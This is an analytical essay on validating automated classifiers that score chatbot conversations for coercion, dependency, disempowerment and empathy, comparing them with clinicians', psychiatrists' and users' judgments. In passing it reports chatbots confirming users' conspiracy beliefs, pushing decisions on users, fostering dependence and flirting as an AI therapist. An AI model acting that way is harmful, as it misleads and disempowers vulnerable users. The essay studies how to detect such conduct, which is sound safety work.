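Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers for disempowerment potential against the ratings of one person, who scored 50 conversations on all seven scales. They drew the conversations from a collection with user feedback and added cases that an early classifier had rated severe. The table groups the 350 human ratings by how far each model's rating was from the person's.

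| Model | Same level | One level off | Two or three levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 260 | 77 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 265 | 51 | 34 |

The researchers chose Opus for the main analysis because 96 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's. That is easier to achieve than it sounds on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answers "mild" misses by more than one level only when the human's rating is "severe". Such a classifier would score 75 per cent if the human's ratings were spread evenly over the four levels. In ordinary traffic, where even the most common severe rating occurs in about one conversation in 300, it would score over 99 per cent on each scale. How impressive 96 per cent is therefore depends on how many of the 350 human ratings were severe.

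One-level errors can also matter a great deal, because many of the study's published rates count moderate and severe conversations together. A classifier that scores a mild conversation as moderate therefore adds it to the total. The exact match rate of 74 per cent is a better guide to these errors. It was lower for the delegated actions scale and higher for the scales on attachment and on reliance and dependency.

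The sample of 50 conversations is also too small to support the rates for rare problems. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 out of 1.5 million. The classifier scored the 110,233 conversations that passed a first screening. If it wrongly rated 1 per cent of those as "severe", those errors alone would produce about 1,100 cases. Even a classifier that made no such mistake in 50 conversations could have a true error rate of up to about 7 per cent.

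The 1,140 cases are unlikely to all be mistakes, because the summaries of severe conversations describe recognizable patterns, such as a chatbot repeatedly confirming that a user is the target of a conspiracy. But the narrow confidence intervals around the study's rates account only for sampling error, not for errors by the classifier.

The first screening used a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded 78 per cent of them and kept 88 per cent of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. The test treated Opus's ratings as correct, so pressure that both models overlook would not lower the 88 per cent figure. Losses at the two stages also compound. If Opus caught 80 per cent of the cases that a careful person would flag, and Haiku kept 88 per cent of those, the pair would catch about 70 per cent.

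A small evaluator might be better suited to this screening role than to choosing replies. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second reading by a better judge, so the developer can set a low threshold and focus on recall.

### Conversations written by clinicians

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) tests its application, ASTRA, against labels from people with clinical training. ASTRA prompts GPT-5-Chat to read a whole conversation between a user and an AI therapist and say whether each of eight problems is present. Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 test conversations and were told to make half of the problems subtle. A clinician and a research assistant coded each conversation, and a third rater settled the 49 disagreements among 800 ratings.

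Szoke tested ASTRA on 50 conversations, revised the prompt slightly, and tested it on the other 50. Across the two rounds, kappa ranged from 0.65 to 1.00 and sensitivity from 0.55 to 1.00. The counts below combine both rounds and were calculated from the published rates.

| Problem | Cases found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| User: thoughts of self-harm | 21 of 21 | 1.00 |
| User: thoughts of harming others | 16 of 17 | 0.90 |
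| User: flirting | 16 of 16 | 0.93 |
| User: using the tool for something else | 11 of 13 | 0.82 |
| AI: flirting | 16 of 17 | 0.96 |
| AI: poor response to thoughts of harming others | 14 of 15 | 0.92 |
| AI: poor response to thoughts of self-harm | 17 of 23 | 0.81 |
| AI: rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 17 of 25 | 0.74 |

ASTRA missed 3 of the 67 problems in users' behavior but 16 of the 80 in the AI's. It did worst at judging whether a response was adequate or appropriate, and much better at spotting something recognizable, such as flirting. Scoring coercion and autonomy support also means judging the AI's conduct, so the last two rows are probably the best guide to how hard that would be.

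These misses are hard to see from accuracy alone. In the second round, ASTRA found only 6 of the 11 conversations with rude or inappropriate remarks, yet its accuracy was 90 per cent. A program that always answered "no" would have been 78 per cent accurate, because most of the conversations had no such remarks.

Agreement would probably be lower on real conversations, because the coders worked from the same instructions as the model and the clinicians wrote the test conversations to illustrate the categories. Real conversations would also contain fewer cases. ASTRA raised no false alarms in the 79 conversations without thoughts of self-harm, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5 per cent. If one real conversation in 200 involved such thoughts, as few as one flag in ten might be right. Szoke does not consider ASTRA ready for deployment, and suggests that such a monitor, like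 a smoke detector, should perhaps lean towards false alarms.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The studies above treat the human labels as correct. Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts agree well enough to justify this. They wrote 90 prompts for each of four chatbots, describing problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction with varying directness. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practicing on other examples. They then rated all 360 replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one.

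Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087, for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, to 0.295, for active listening. By a common convention, anything under 0.40 is poor.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about the most dangerous topics. Their ratings were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the worst category, although their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher than the one for suicidal thoughts. The differences between topics are modest, at most about a seventh of a point.

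In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first checked whether a reply could hurt someone and mostly passed replies that couldn't. Expert B worried about replies so cold that the user would close the chat and never seek help. Expert C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional.

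Expert C's rule led them to give 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. Expert A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects clinical philosophy, and that more discussion would only pressure someone to abandon a defensible view. The interviews partly support this, but the rubric also seems to have contributed to the disagreement. Level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 describes a reply that states the AI's role clearly and recommends professional care. A reply that recommends care, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither level, so A and C each had to decide which half of the description mattered.

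Asking two separate questions would probably remove much of that gap. A and C could easily agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. They would still disagree about how much a missing reminder matters, but a developer could see that disagreement and choose openly. Similarly, for a coercion rubric, experts could mark orders, threats, guilt and real options separately before anyone combines them into a score.

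The evidence for three coherent philosophies also has a flaw. Jafari and colleagues infer that C saw the most danger because C gave the highest ratings on the two harm factors, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But in their rubric, a 5 on those factors means no foreseeable harm. Either C judged the replies safer than the other two raters did, or C used the scale backwards and part of the disagreement is a mistake.

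The experts did not always distinguish between the factors. Their ratings for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at .914, so the two scales contained little separate information. The correlation between empathy and boundaries was .051 for Expert C and .901 for Expert B, who seems to have given most replies similar scores on both. This is the halo effect that Campbell and Fiske described, and ratings affected by it can't confirm that an evaluator distinguishes between the two constructs.

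### The highest correlation an evaluator could reach

The intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295 measure the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings, and they are lower when one psychiatrist is consistently harsher than the others. Jafari and colleagues also report the reliability of the three psychiatrists' average rating. The square root of each reliability is the highest correlation an evaluator could be expected to reach with the corresponding ratings if it perfectly predicted what the psychiatrists have in common.

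| Factor | Reliability, one rater | Ceiling | Reliability, average of three | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | .087 | .29 | .223 | .47 |
| Likelihood of harm | .161 | .40 | .366 | .60 |
| Severity of harm | .186 | .43 | .406 | .64 |
| Correctness | .204 | .45 | .434 | .66 |
| Empathy and validation | .204 | .45 | .435 | .66 |
| Relevance | .256 | .51 | .507 | .71 |
| Actionability | .274 | .52 | .532 | .73 |
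| Active listening | .295 | .54 | .556 | .75 |

An evaluator whose scores correlate at .4 with one psychiatrist's ratings might be excellent or mediocre. By the Spearman-Brown formula, labels with a reliability of .8 would require about 10 psychiatrists per reply for active listening and about 42 for boundaries.

The ceiling for boundaries is too low for many purposes, though, because it counts differences in the psychiatrists' harshness as error. Constant differences in harshness don't affect a correlation when the same three people rate every reply. The psychiatrists' average ratings for boundaries were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, and these differences contribute a variance of about 0.82. Suppose that each psychiatrist's ratings varied around their own average with a variance of 0.4, which is plausible given how rarely C gave a rating other than 2. Leaving out harshness then raises the reliability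 of the three-person average from .22 to about .52, and the ceiling from .47 to about .72. The lower ceiling still applies when different psychiatrists rate different replies.

C's much lower ratings overall also explain why Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was negative (−0.203). Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as one psychiatrist scoring high where the others scored low, but the intraclass correlation was above zero, which means that the three sets of ratings tended, weakly, to rise and fall together.

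These ceilings also apply only to an evaluator that predicts the judgment that all three experts share. An evaluator trained to imitate Expert C could score well above them on agreement with C, because C's rule of looking for a reminder that the chatbot is an AI is easy to learn.

### How far the psychiatrists' disagreement generalizes

Jafari and colleagues claim only that qualified experts sometimes disagree this much, and three experts are enough to show that. They call the result an existence proof and ask for replication. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't show how much psychiatrists disagree in general. The published confidence intervals account only for the choice of replies, not the choice of experts, and the figure for boundaries could have been far higher with a different Expert C.

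The rubric was new and nobody rated the same reply twice, so we can't tell lasting differences between the psychiatrists from ordinary inconsistency within each of them. Longer training might have raised agreement, but Jafari and colleagues reasonably worry that experts who talk until they agree end up measuring the group's conformity.

The psychiatrists also rated single replies to invented users. Expert B pointed out that each rater has to imagine the reader and may imagine someone different. More context could therefore reduce disagreement, but it could also give the experts more to disagree about.

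The figures were also low because the rated replies were fairly similar, which reduces reliability. All came from capable chatbots, and each psychiatrist's overall average was between 3.6 and 4.2. The same psychiatrists would probably have looked more reliable on a set that included some terrible replies. Low reliability is still a concern for developers who use best-of-n selection, because several candidates from one chatbot for one prompt are likely to be even more alike.

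These objections weaken the study as an estimate, but a developer still can't assume that hiring psychiatrists will produce consistent labels. The companion-app coders in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, who had no clinical training, reached a median alpha of 0.76. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but it suggests that coders agree more when asked whether a described behavior is present than when asked how good or harmful a reply is. Jafari and colleagues recommend computing reliability for each factor before averaging, asking experts to state their clinical approach in advance, and sending the replies they disagree about most to human review.

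### Correcting a rate with a small expert sample

Experts can't read every conversation, but a few hundred of their labels can correct an average that an imperfect evaluator has produced. The oldest method, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening. If a detector flags a share *p* of messages, some flags are real cases and some are false alarms, so *p* = π*r* + (1 − π)*f*. Solving for the true rate gives:

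π = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The detector of reliance for comfort would flag about 6.1 per cent of messages. Given its recall of .775 and false-positive rate of 5.06 per cent, the formula corrects this figure to the true rate of 1.4 per cent.

When a behavior is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-positive rate. If experts had estimated that rate from 400 negative messages, its plausible range would be about 3 to 8 per cent, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 4 per cent. The method also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in the expert sample as in ordinary use, which would be false if the sample were full of deliberately hard negatives.

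Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, works for averages of scores as well as for rates. The developer averages the evaluator's scores over all the replies, then adds the average difference between expert and evaluator on a random sample that experts have rated:

corrected average = average score on all replies + average of (expert rating − score) on the sample

Suppose a coercion evaluator averages 2.40 over 100,000 replies. On a random 500 of them, it averages 2.45 and the experts average 1.95. Subtracting the 0.50 difference from 2.40 gives a corrected average of 1.90 and cancels out the evaluator's bias, whatever its cause. The better the evaluator tracks the experts, the less the correction depends on which replies were sampled. If the experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the differences between the evaluator's scores and theirs have one of 0.6, the 500 expert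 ratings estimate the average about as precisely as 890 would without the evaluator.

Experts still have to read many messages to check scores for rare problems. At a rate of 1.4 per cent, 500 random messages would contain about seven cases. A developer can have experts read a larger share of the flagged messages and weight the results accordingly, but the cases the detector missed are scattered among thousands of unflagged messages.

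Both methods correct an average but not individual scores. They can show that a chatbot is less coercive on average than its scores suggest, but they can't correct a bad choice between two replies that was based on those scores.

They also treat the experts' ratings as the truth. If a developer used the psychiatrists' ratings to correct an evaluator's average for boundaries, the corrected average would be about 3.8 with Expert A's ratings and 2.1 with Expert C's. More ratings from either expert would only make that expert's figure more precise.

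### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test checks whether an evaluator can take an expert's place by comparing the evaluator with each expert in turn. It requires at least three experts who have rated the same set of replies, which often numbers 50 to 100.

The developer sets one expert aside and checks, for each reply, whether the evaluator's score or that expert's rating is closer to the remaining experts' ratings. The developer then compares how often each is at least as close as the other. The evaluator wins against the expert if its rate is no more than a set margin below the expert's and the result is statistically significant. The margin reflects how much cheaper the evaluator is, and is typically 20 percentage points when the humans are experts. The developer repeats this for every expert and accepts the evaluator if it wins against at least half of them.

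The test is useful because it compares an evaluator with real experts, who disagree with each other, instead of with perfection. But it assumes that the remaining experts are a sensible standard for judging the one set aside, and that assumption fails when they disagree as much as the three psychiatrists did.

Suppose Experts A and B rate a reply 4 for boundaries, Expert C rates it 2, and a useless evaluator gives every reply a 3.

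| Expert set aside | Remaining ratings | Expert's average squared distance | Evaluator's average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 4 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B (4) | 4 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C (2) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 |

The evaluator comes closer every time. If most replies followed this pattern, it would pass the test against all three psychiatrists without using the text of the replies. To guard against this, a developer can run the same test on a constant score and a score based on reply length, and accept the evaluator only if both of those scores fail.

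## Checking scores against users' own judgments

The student whose chatbot told them to close the laptop knows whether the order felt coercive or welcome, whether they were about to stop anyway, and how they would manage tomorrow without the chatbot. No coder or psychiatrist can read these things in the transcript.

The student may still be a poor judge of the reply. They can't know what they would have decided on their own, and they may be so relieved at not having to choose that they don't notice the chatbot chose for them. Pressure also works best on people who don't notice it, and a user who depends on a chatbot has a reason to think well of it.

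A developer can collect several kinds of evidence from users, and each suits a different claim.

| Criterion | Typical question | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Thumbs up or thumbs down? | At once | Favors whatever pleases |
| Perceived pressure or autonomy | Did you feel free to decide otherwise? | After the conversation | Misses pressure the user didn't notice |
| Later outcomes | Regret, distress on losing access, less time with other people | Weeks later | Has many other causes |

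A student might give a chatbot's reply a thumbs up at midnight, say the next day that it felt a little pushy, and find a month later that they can't plan a day without the chatbot. A coercion score should mainly predict the next-day judgment and a dependency score the one a month later, but neither needs to predict the thumbs up.

### What approval measures

Sharma and colleagues ran their disempowerment classifiers on more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs had a higher share of thumbs up than the average for the whole collection, as did those with the same potential for distorted value judgments or actions. The pattern was consistent across subject areas.

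Among conversations with signs of actual disempowerment, users rated those with distortion of value judgments or actions well below average, but rated those with distortion of beliefs above average.

The data only weakly support the conclusion that users' approval is misleading at first and becomes accurate once they see the consequences. The classifiers often recognized distorted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" will probably not click thumbs up. The low ratings for distorted actions therefore follow partly from the definition. The high ratings for distorted beliefs do too, because a typical sign of those was a grateful remark such as "you've opened my eyes".

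Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are also not a random sample. Suppose 100 users get a pushy reply, which 60 of them like and 40 resent. If one in ten of the pleased users clicks but only one in twenty of the resentful ones does, the developer sees six thumbs up and two down, or 75 per cent approval instead of 60. The data also cannot show how the same users would have rated a less directive reply. Some may have wanted a decision made for them, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer.

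User approval is the wrong criterion for a coercion or autonomy score. A good evaluator could score poorly against approval because users liked the replies it marked down, and an evaluator that rewarded confident orders could score well. If a developer fitted the weights on several scores to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the weight on autonomy support might even be negative. Approval is still worth recording, since a developer will want to know how much user satisfaction falls when a chatbot is made less coercive.

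### Users' ratings of each reply

For empathy, also a relational construct, people have rated the individual replies they received. Over about four weeks, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, asked employees of a large technology company to use a chatbot whenever they wanted help. After each conversation, participants rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good" on seven dimensions, such as understanding their feelings and remembering what they had said earlier. The 109 people who finished the study supplied 695 conversations.

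Participants' comments show what an observer would miss. One participant marked a reply down for not including videos they had never asked for. Another told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were overwhelming, and it apologized and offered three. An outside rater might well have praised that response, but the participant found the empathy superficial.

Suh and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the seven definitions and had it rate 672 of the conversations. Its ratings had a rank correlation of .369 with the users' own, so they separated better conversations from worse ones to some extent. It matched the user's exact level 48.7 per cent of the time, but always answering "very good" would have been right 47 per cent of the time. Suh and colleagues also report that 96 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the user's, but always answering "good" would have achieved 97 per cent. This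 is because users' averages rounded to "neutral", "good" or "very good" in 652 of the 672 conversations.

A newer model might do better, and empathy may be harder to judge from text than an order or a threat. But some of the missing information, such as a wish the user kept to themselves, was never in the conversation, so no evaluator can recover it.

Participants who had rated at least one reply "poor" or "very poor" on some dimension later gave the whole conversation much lower ratings than other participants did (*d* = 1.14). The order of the questions may have inflated this difference, because participants rated the individual replies just before the conversation as a whole. If the effect is real, developers should test the worst score in a conversation, as well as the average, against users' judgments. Nine replies that score 1 for coercion and one that scores 5 have the same average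 (1.4) as six replies that score 1 and four that score 2, but a user may remember only the first conversation as pushy.

Users can fail to distinguish constructs when rating them, as the psychiatrists did. The seven dimensions had an internal consistency of .94, which suggests that participants were mostly reporting one general impression. That impression correlated .60 with wanting to use the chatbot again and .66 with having had a positive interaction. A questionnaire about pressure could easily end up measuring approval too. Before using one as a criterion, a developer should check that some people who liked a reply also say that it pressured them.

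### Classifiers beside questionnaires

The largest comparison of automatic scores with users' self-reports is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. It used 25 classifiers, each a language model prompted with a single question. Five checked a conversation for broad themes, such as loneliness or potential dependence on the model. If a relevant theme was present, others checked for specific cues, such as distress when the chatbot was unavailable or the chatbot's use of a pet name.

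Phang and colleagues first applied the classifiers to ordinary ChatGPT use. About 400 users had enough English conversations and had completed a survey. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often, which is modest evidence of convergence. The paper reports this as a trend in averages, without a correlation coefficient, and the survey was a pop-up that users could ignore.

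They also ran a randomized trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial. They answered questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

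Participants who were lonelier or less social at the start triggered the classifiers more often. There was no similar pattern for participants who reported more dependence or problematic use when these were first measured, after a week. This is discouraging for detecting dependency from transcripts, but it would have been hard to detect in this trial because most participants had little of it. Average dependence at that point was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

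Comparisons between groups gave mixed results.

| Group | Emotional cues found by classifiers | Self-reported dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, compared with light users | More | Higher |
| Text users, compared with voice users | More | Higher |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | More | Lower |

The last two differences in dependence come from analyses that hold time spent constant. The difference for personal topics is only 0.06 points, and it faded among participants who talked for longer each day. Still, the difference in questionnaire scores is in the opposite direction to the difference in classifier scores. This is probably because the researchers had told this group to discuss personal matters, which produces emotional language whether or not anyone becomes dependent. In ordinary use, people choose to talk about their feelings, so the same cues may be more informative.

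The agreement on heavy users is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they tended to have longer conversations and a conversation counted as positive if any message set off the classifier. A classifier that wrongly fires on 1 per cent of messages will flag about 10 per cent of ten-message conversations and 45 per cent of sixty-message ones. Phang and colleagues corrected for this and found a broadly similar pattern, with relatively lower rates for the heaviest users.

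Time spent is therefore the baseline for a dependency evaluator. It correlated −.217 with the change in how much participants socialized, so heavier users tended to socialize somewhat less by the end. That accounts for under 5 per cent of the variation and doesn't show that the chatbot caused the change. But developers can measure time spent very easily, so an evaluator that predicts later withdrawal no better than time spent does adds nothing, even if its flags look sensible.

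### Therapists, patients and observers

Psychotherapy researchers have for decades compared how clients and therapists see their relationship. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 82 samples and 6,138 clients, found a correlation of .28 between a therapist's empathy and how well the client did. An earlier version (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) reported .31. Ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy, which check whether a therapist can tell what the client is thinking or feeling.

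Patients, clinicians and outside observers often disagree about the same relationship. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' and doctors' ratings of the doctor's empathy correlated at only .12. Patients' ratings were associated with their anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being after the consultation, but doctors' ratings were not associated with any of these. *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction* compared clients with outside observers, whose position is closer to that of someone labeling transcripts. Their ratings of the working alliance (the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks) correlated at .07.

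These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The clients in the alcohol study gave almost identical ratings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 around an average of 81.8, which left observers little variation to predict. Patients also have an advantage in predicting outcomes they report themselves, since a cheerful patient may rate both the doctor and their own well-being highly. Even so, *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings of empathy predicted therapy success better than those of therapists or observers.

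*A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* looks at young people in mental health and addiction treatment, and separates how clients generally rated a therapist from each client's own view of the relationship. A client's own view was associated with that client's outcome, but therapists whom clients generally rated highly were no more likely to get good results. If the same is true of chatbots, an evaluator that predicts how an average user would react may miss the individual user's view, which is more relevant to how that user fares.

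Visible techniques are a poor substitute for the client's view. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between effectiveness and whether therapists reflected clients' feelings back to them. They suggest that effectiveness depends on how well a reflection fits what the client has just expressed. The effect of the phrase "it's your choice" may similarly depend on how well it fits what the user has just expressed.

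It is unclear how far this carries over to autonomy support. Some researchers ask the recipient to rate it and others use an observer, so the two kinds of rating seldom describe the same events. I expect recipients and observers to disagree less about controlling language, which is mostly identifiable from the wording, than about whether the recipient felt understood.

### When the score changes the answers

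Once a chatbot acts on a score, it can change the judgments that the developer later uses to check the score. *Mental AI* (2026) calls this post-deployment criterion endogeneity. Suppose a dependency evaluator gives a conversation a high score and the chatbot responds, "You seem to be relying on me a lot." A month later, the user reports high dependency on a questionnaire. The evaluator may have been right, the remark may have made the user anxious and more dependent, or the remark may have led them to describe ordinary use as reliance. The correlation between score and questionnaire would rise in all three cases.

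To separate such explanations, *Mental AI* distinguishes a person's actual state from their interpretation and report of it, their behavior, and how other people and institutions treat them. Each can change without the others. A hidden score can affect them only through something the system does, such as giving a different reply, so a developer who only records scores avoids the problem.

Selecting replies by score can also make a good evaluator look worse. Suppose that, across all the replies a chatbot might write, a coercion score correlates .50 with the pressure users would feel. If users see only the lowest-scoring of every five replies, and both quantities follow a bell curve, the correlation among the replies they see falls to about .36, because selection has removed most of the high scores.

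Use alone can shift users' standards. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. They rated the AI's support above a person's only if they had chosen the AI. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

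Shi and colleagues also followed 981 people for 28 days, apparently in the same trial that Phang and colleagues report. Daily conversations shifted participants' preferences from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Participants with personal topics had reported slightly less dependence than the open-ended group, so two measures of reliance on a chatbot may give different results in the same trial. A developer also can't treat a rise in users' ratings over several months as proof of better replies, because the users may have come to prefer AI, and those who disliked it may have left.

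### Following the same users over time

To separate these explanations, a developer could score every reply, keep the scores hidden, and assign users at random to two versions of the chatbot. One version would return whichever of five candidate replies the evaluator scored as least coercive, and the other would return one of the five at random. Users of the random version would receive replies from across the full range of scores, so selection would not distort the correlation between score and felt pressure.

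Before asking for advice, users would note which way they were leaning. Right after some conversations, they would rate how free they felt to decide otherwise. Two weeks later, they would reread the conversation and say whether they still stood by what they did. With their consent, the developer would also record what users did, how often they came back, and how they coped during a planned two-day break from the service. Half of the users would skip the immediate rating, in case being asked about pressure makes people look for it.

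The table shows what each explanation predicts for users of the selecting version, compared with the random one.

| What selection did | Pressure felt at once | Regret after two weeks | Dropping one's own plan for the chatbot's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced pressure | Lower | Lower | Less often |
| Made pressure harder to notice | Lower | Same or higher | As often or more |
| Changed how users answer | Lower | Lower | As often |

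The last column needs careful interpretation because people also change their plans when they hear a good reason. A change of plan suggests pressure mainly when the user later regrets it or can't explain it.

Researchers should also compare each user's ratings of high-scoring and low-scoring replies with each other. In the simplest version:

felt pressure = user's usual rating + *b* × score + error

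The first term accounts for some users rating everything harshly or kindly, and *b* shows whether a given user feels more pressed when the score is higher. If *b* is near zero, any correlation across the whole sample comes from differences between users, which do not help in choosing a reply.

Such a study would be expensive. If 10 per cent of users regretted a decision under the random version and 7 per cent under the other version, the developer would need about 1,350 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If users completed the study at the same rate as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the developer would have to recruit about 7,000. Users who felt pushed, or who found they could do without the chatbot, may also be more likely to drop out. A smaller study could still measure *b*, since each user would supply many ratings.

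### Whether users should have the final say

There is a good case for letting users' judgments override everyone else's. A developer who tells users they are wrong about having chosen freely does little to support their autonomy. Users also live with the consequences. The usual alternative is to defer to experts, but the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies disagreed so much that a developer would first have to decide which of them to believe.

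The argument against checking scores against users' judgments is that users can be content but mistaken. In the roughly 50 conversations that Sharma and colleagues summarize as actual distortion of beliefs, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other false ideas that the chatbot had confirmed. Some had ended relationships or lost money, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. People with controlling partners may likewise describe the control as care. Users who have never been without a chatbot can only guess whether they could manage without one.

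I find the objection convincing for some questions but not others. Users should have the last word on whether a reply felt like pressure, because nobody else has access to the feeling. They shouldn't have it on whether a belief is true or how they would cope with an outage, because other evidence can settle those questions. Whether a reply was coercive depends on the rubric. The user's answer is the criterion if the rubric defines coercion as felt pressure, but if it also counts guilt the user didn't notice, a reply can be coercive even when the user felt nothing.

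A developer can therefore give more weight to complaints than to their absence. When a user reports pressure from a reply with a low coercion score, the evaluator probably missed something, and the reply belongs in the next round of labeling. If a reply scores high but the user reports no pressure, the evaluator may be wrong or the pressure may have worked, and the developer should wait for the two-week answer before deciding.
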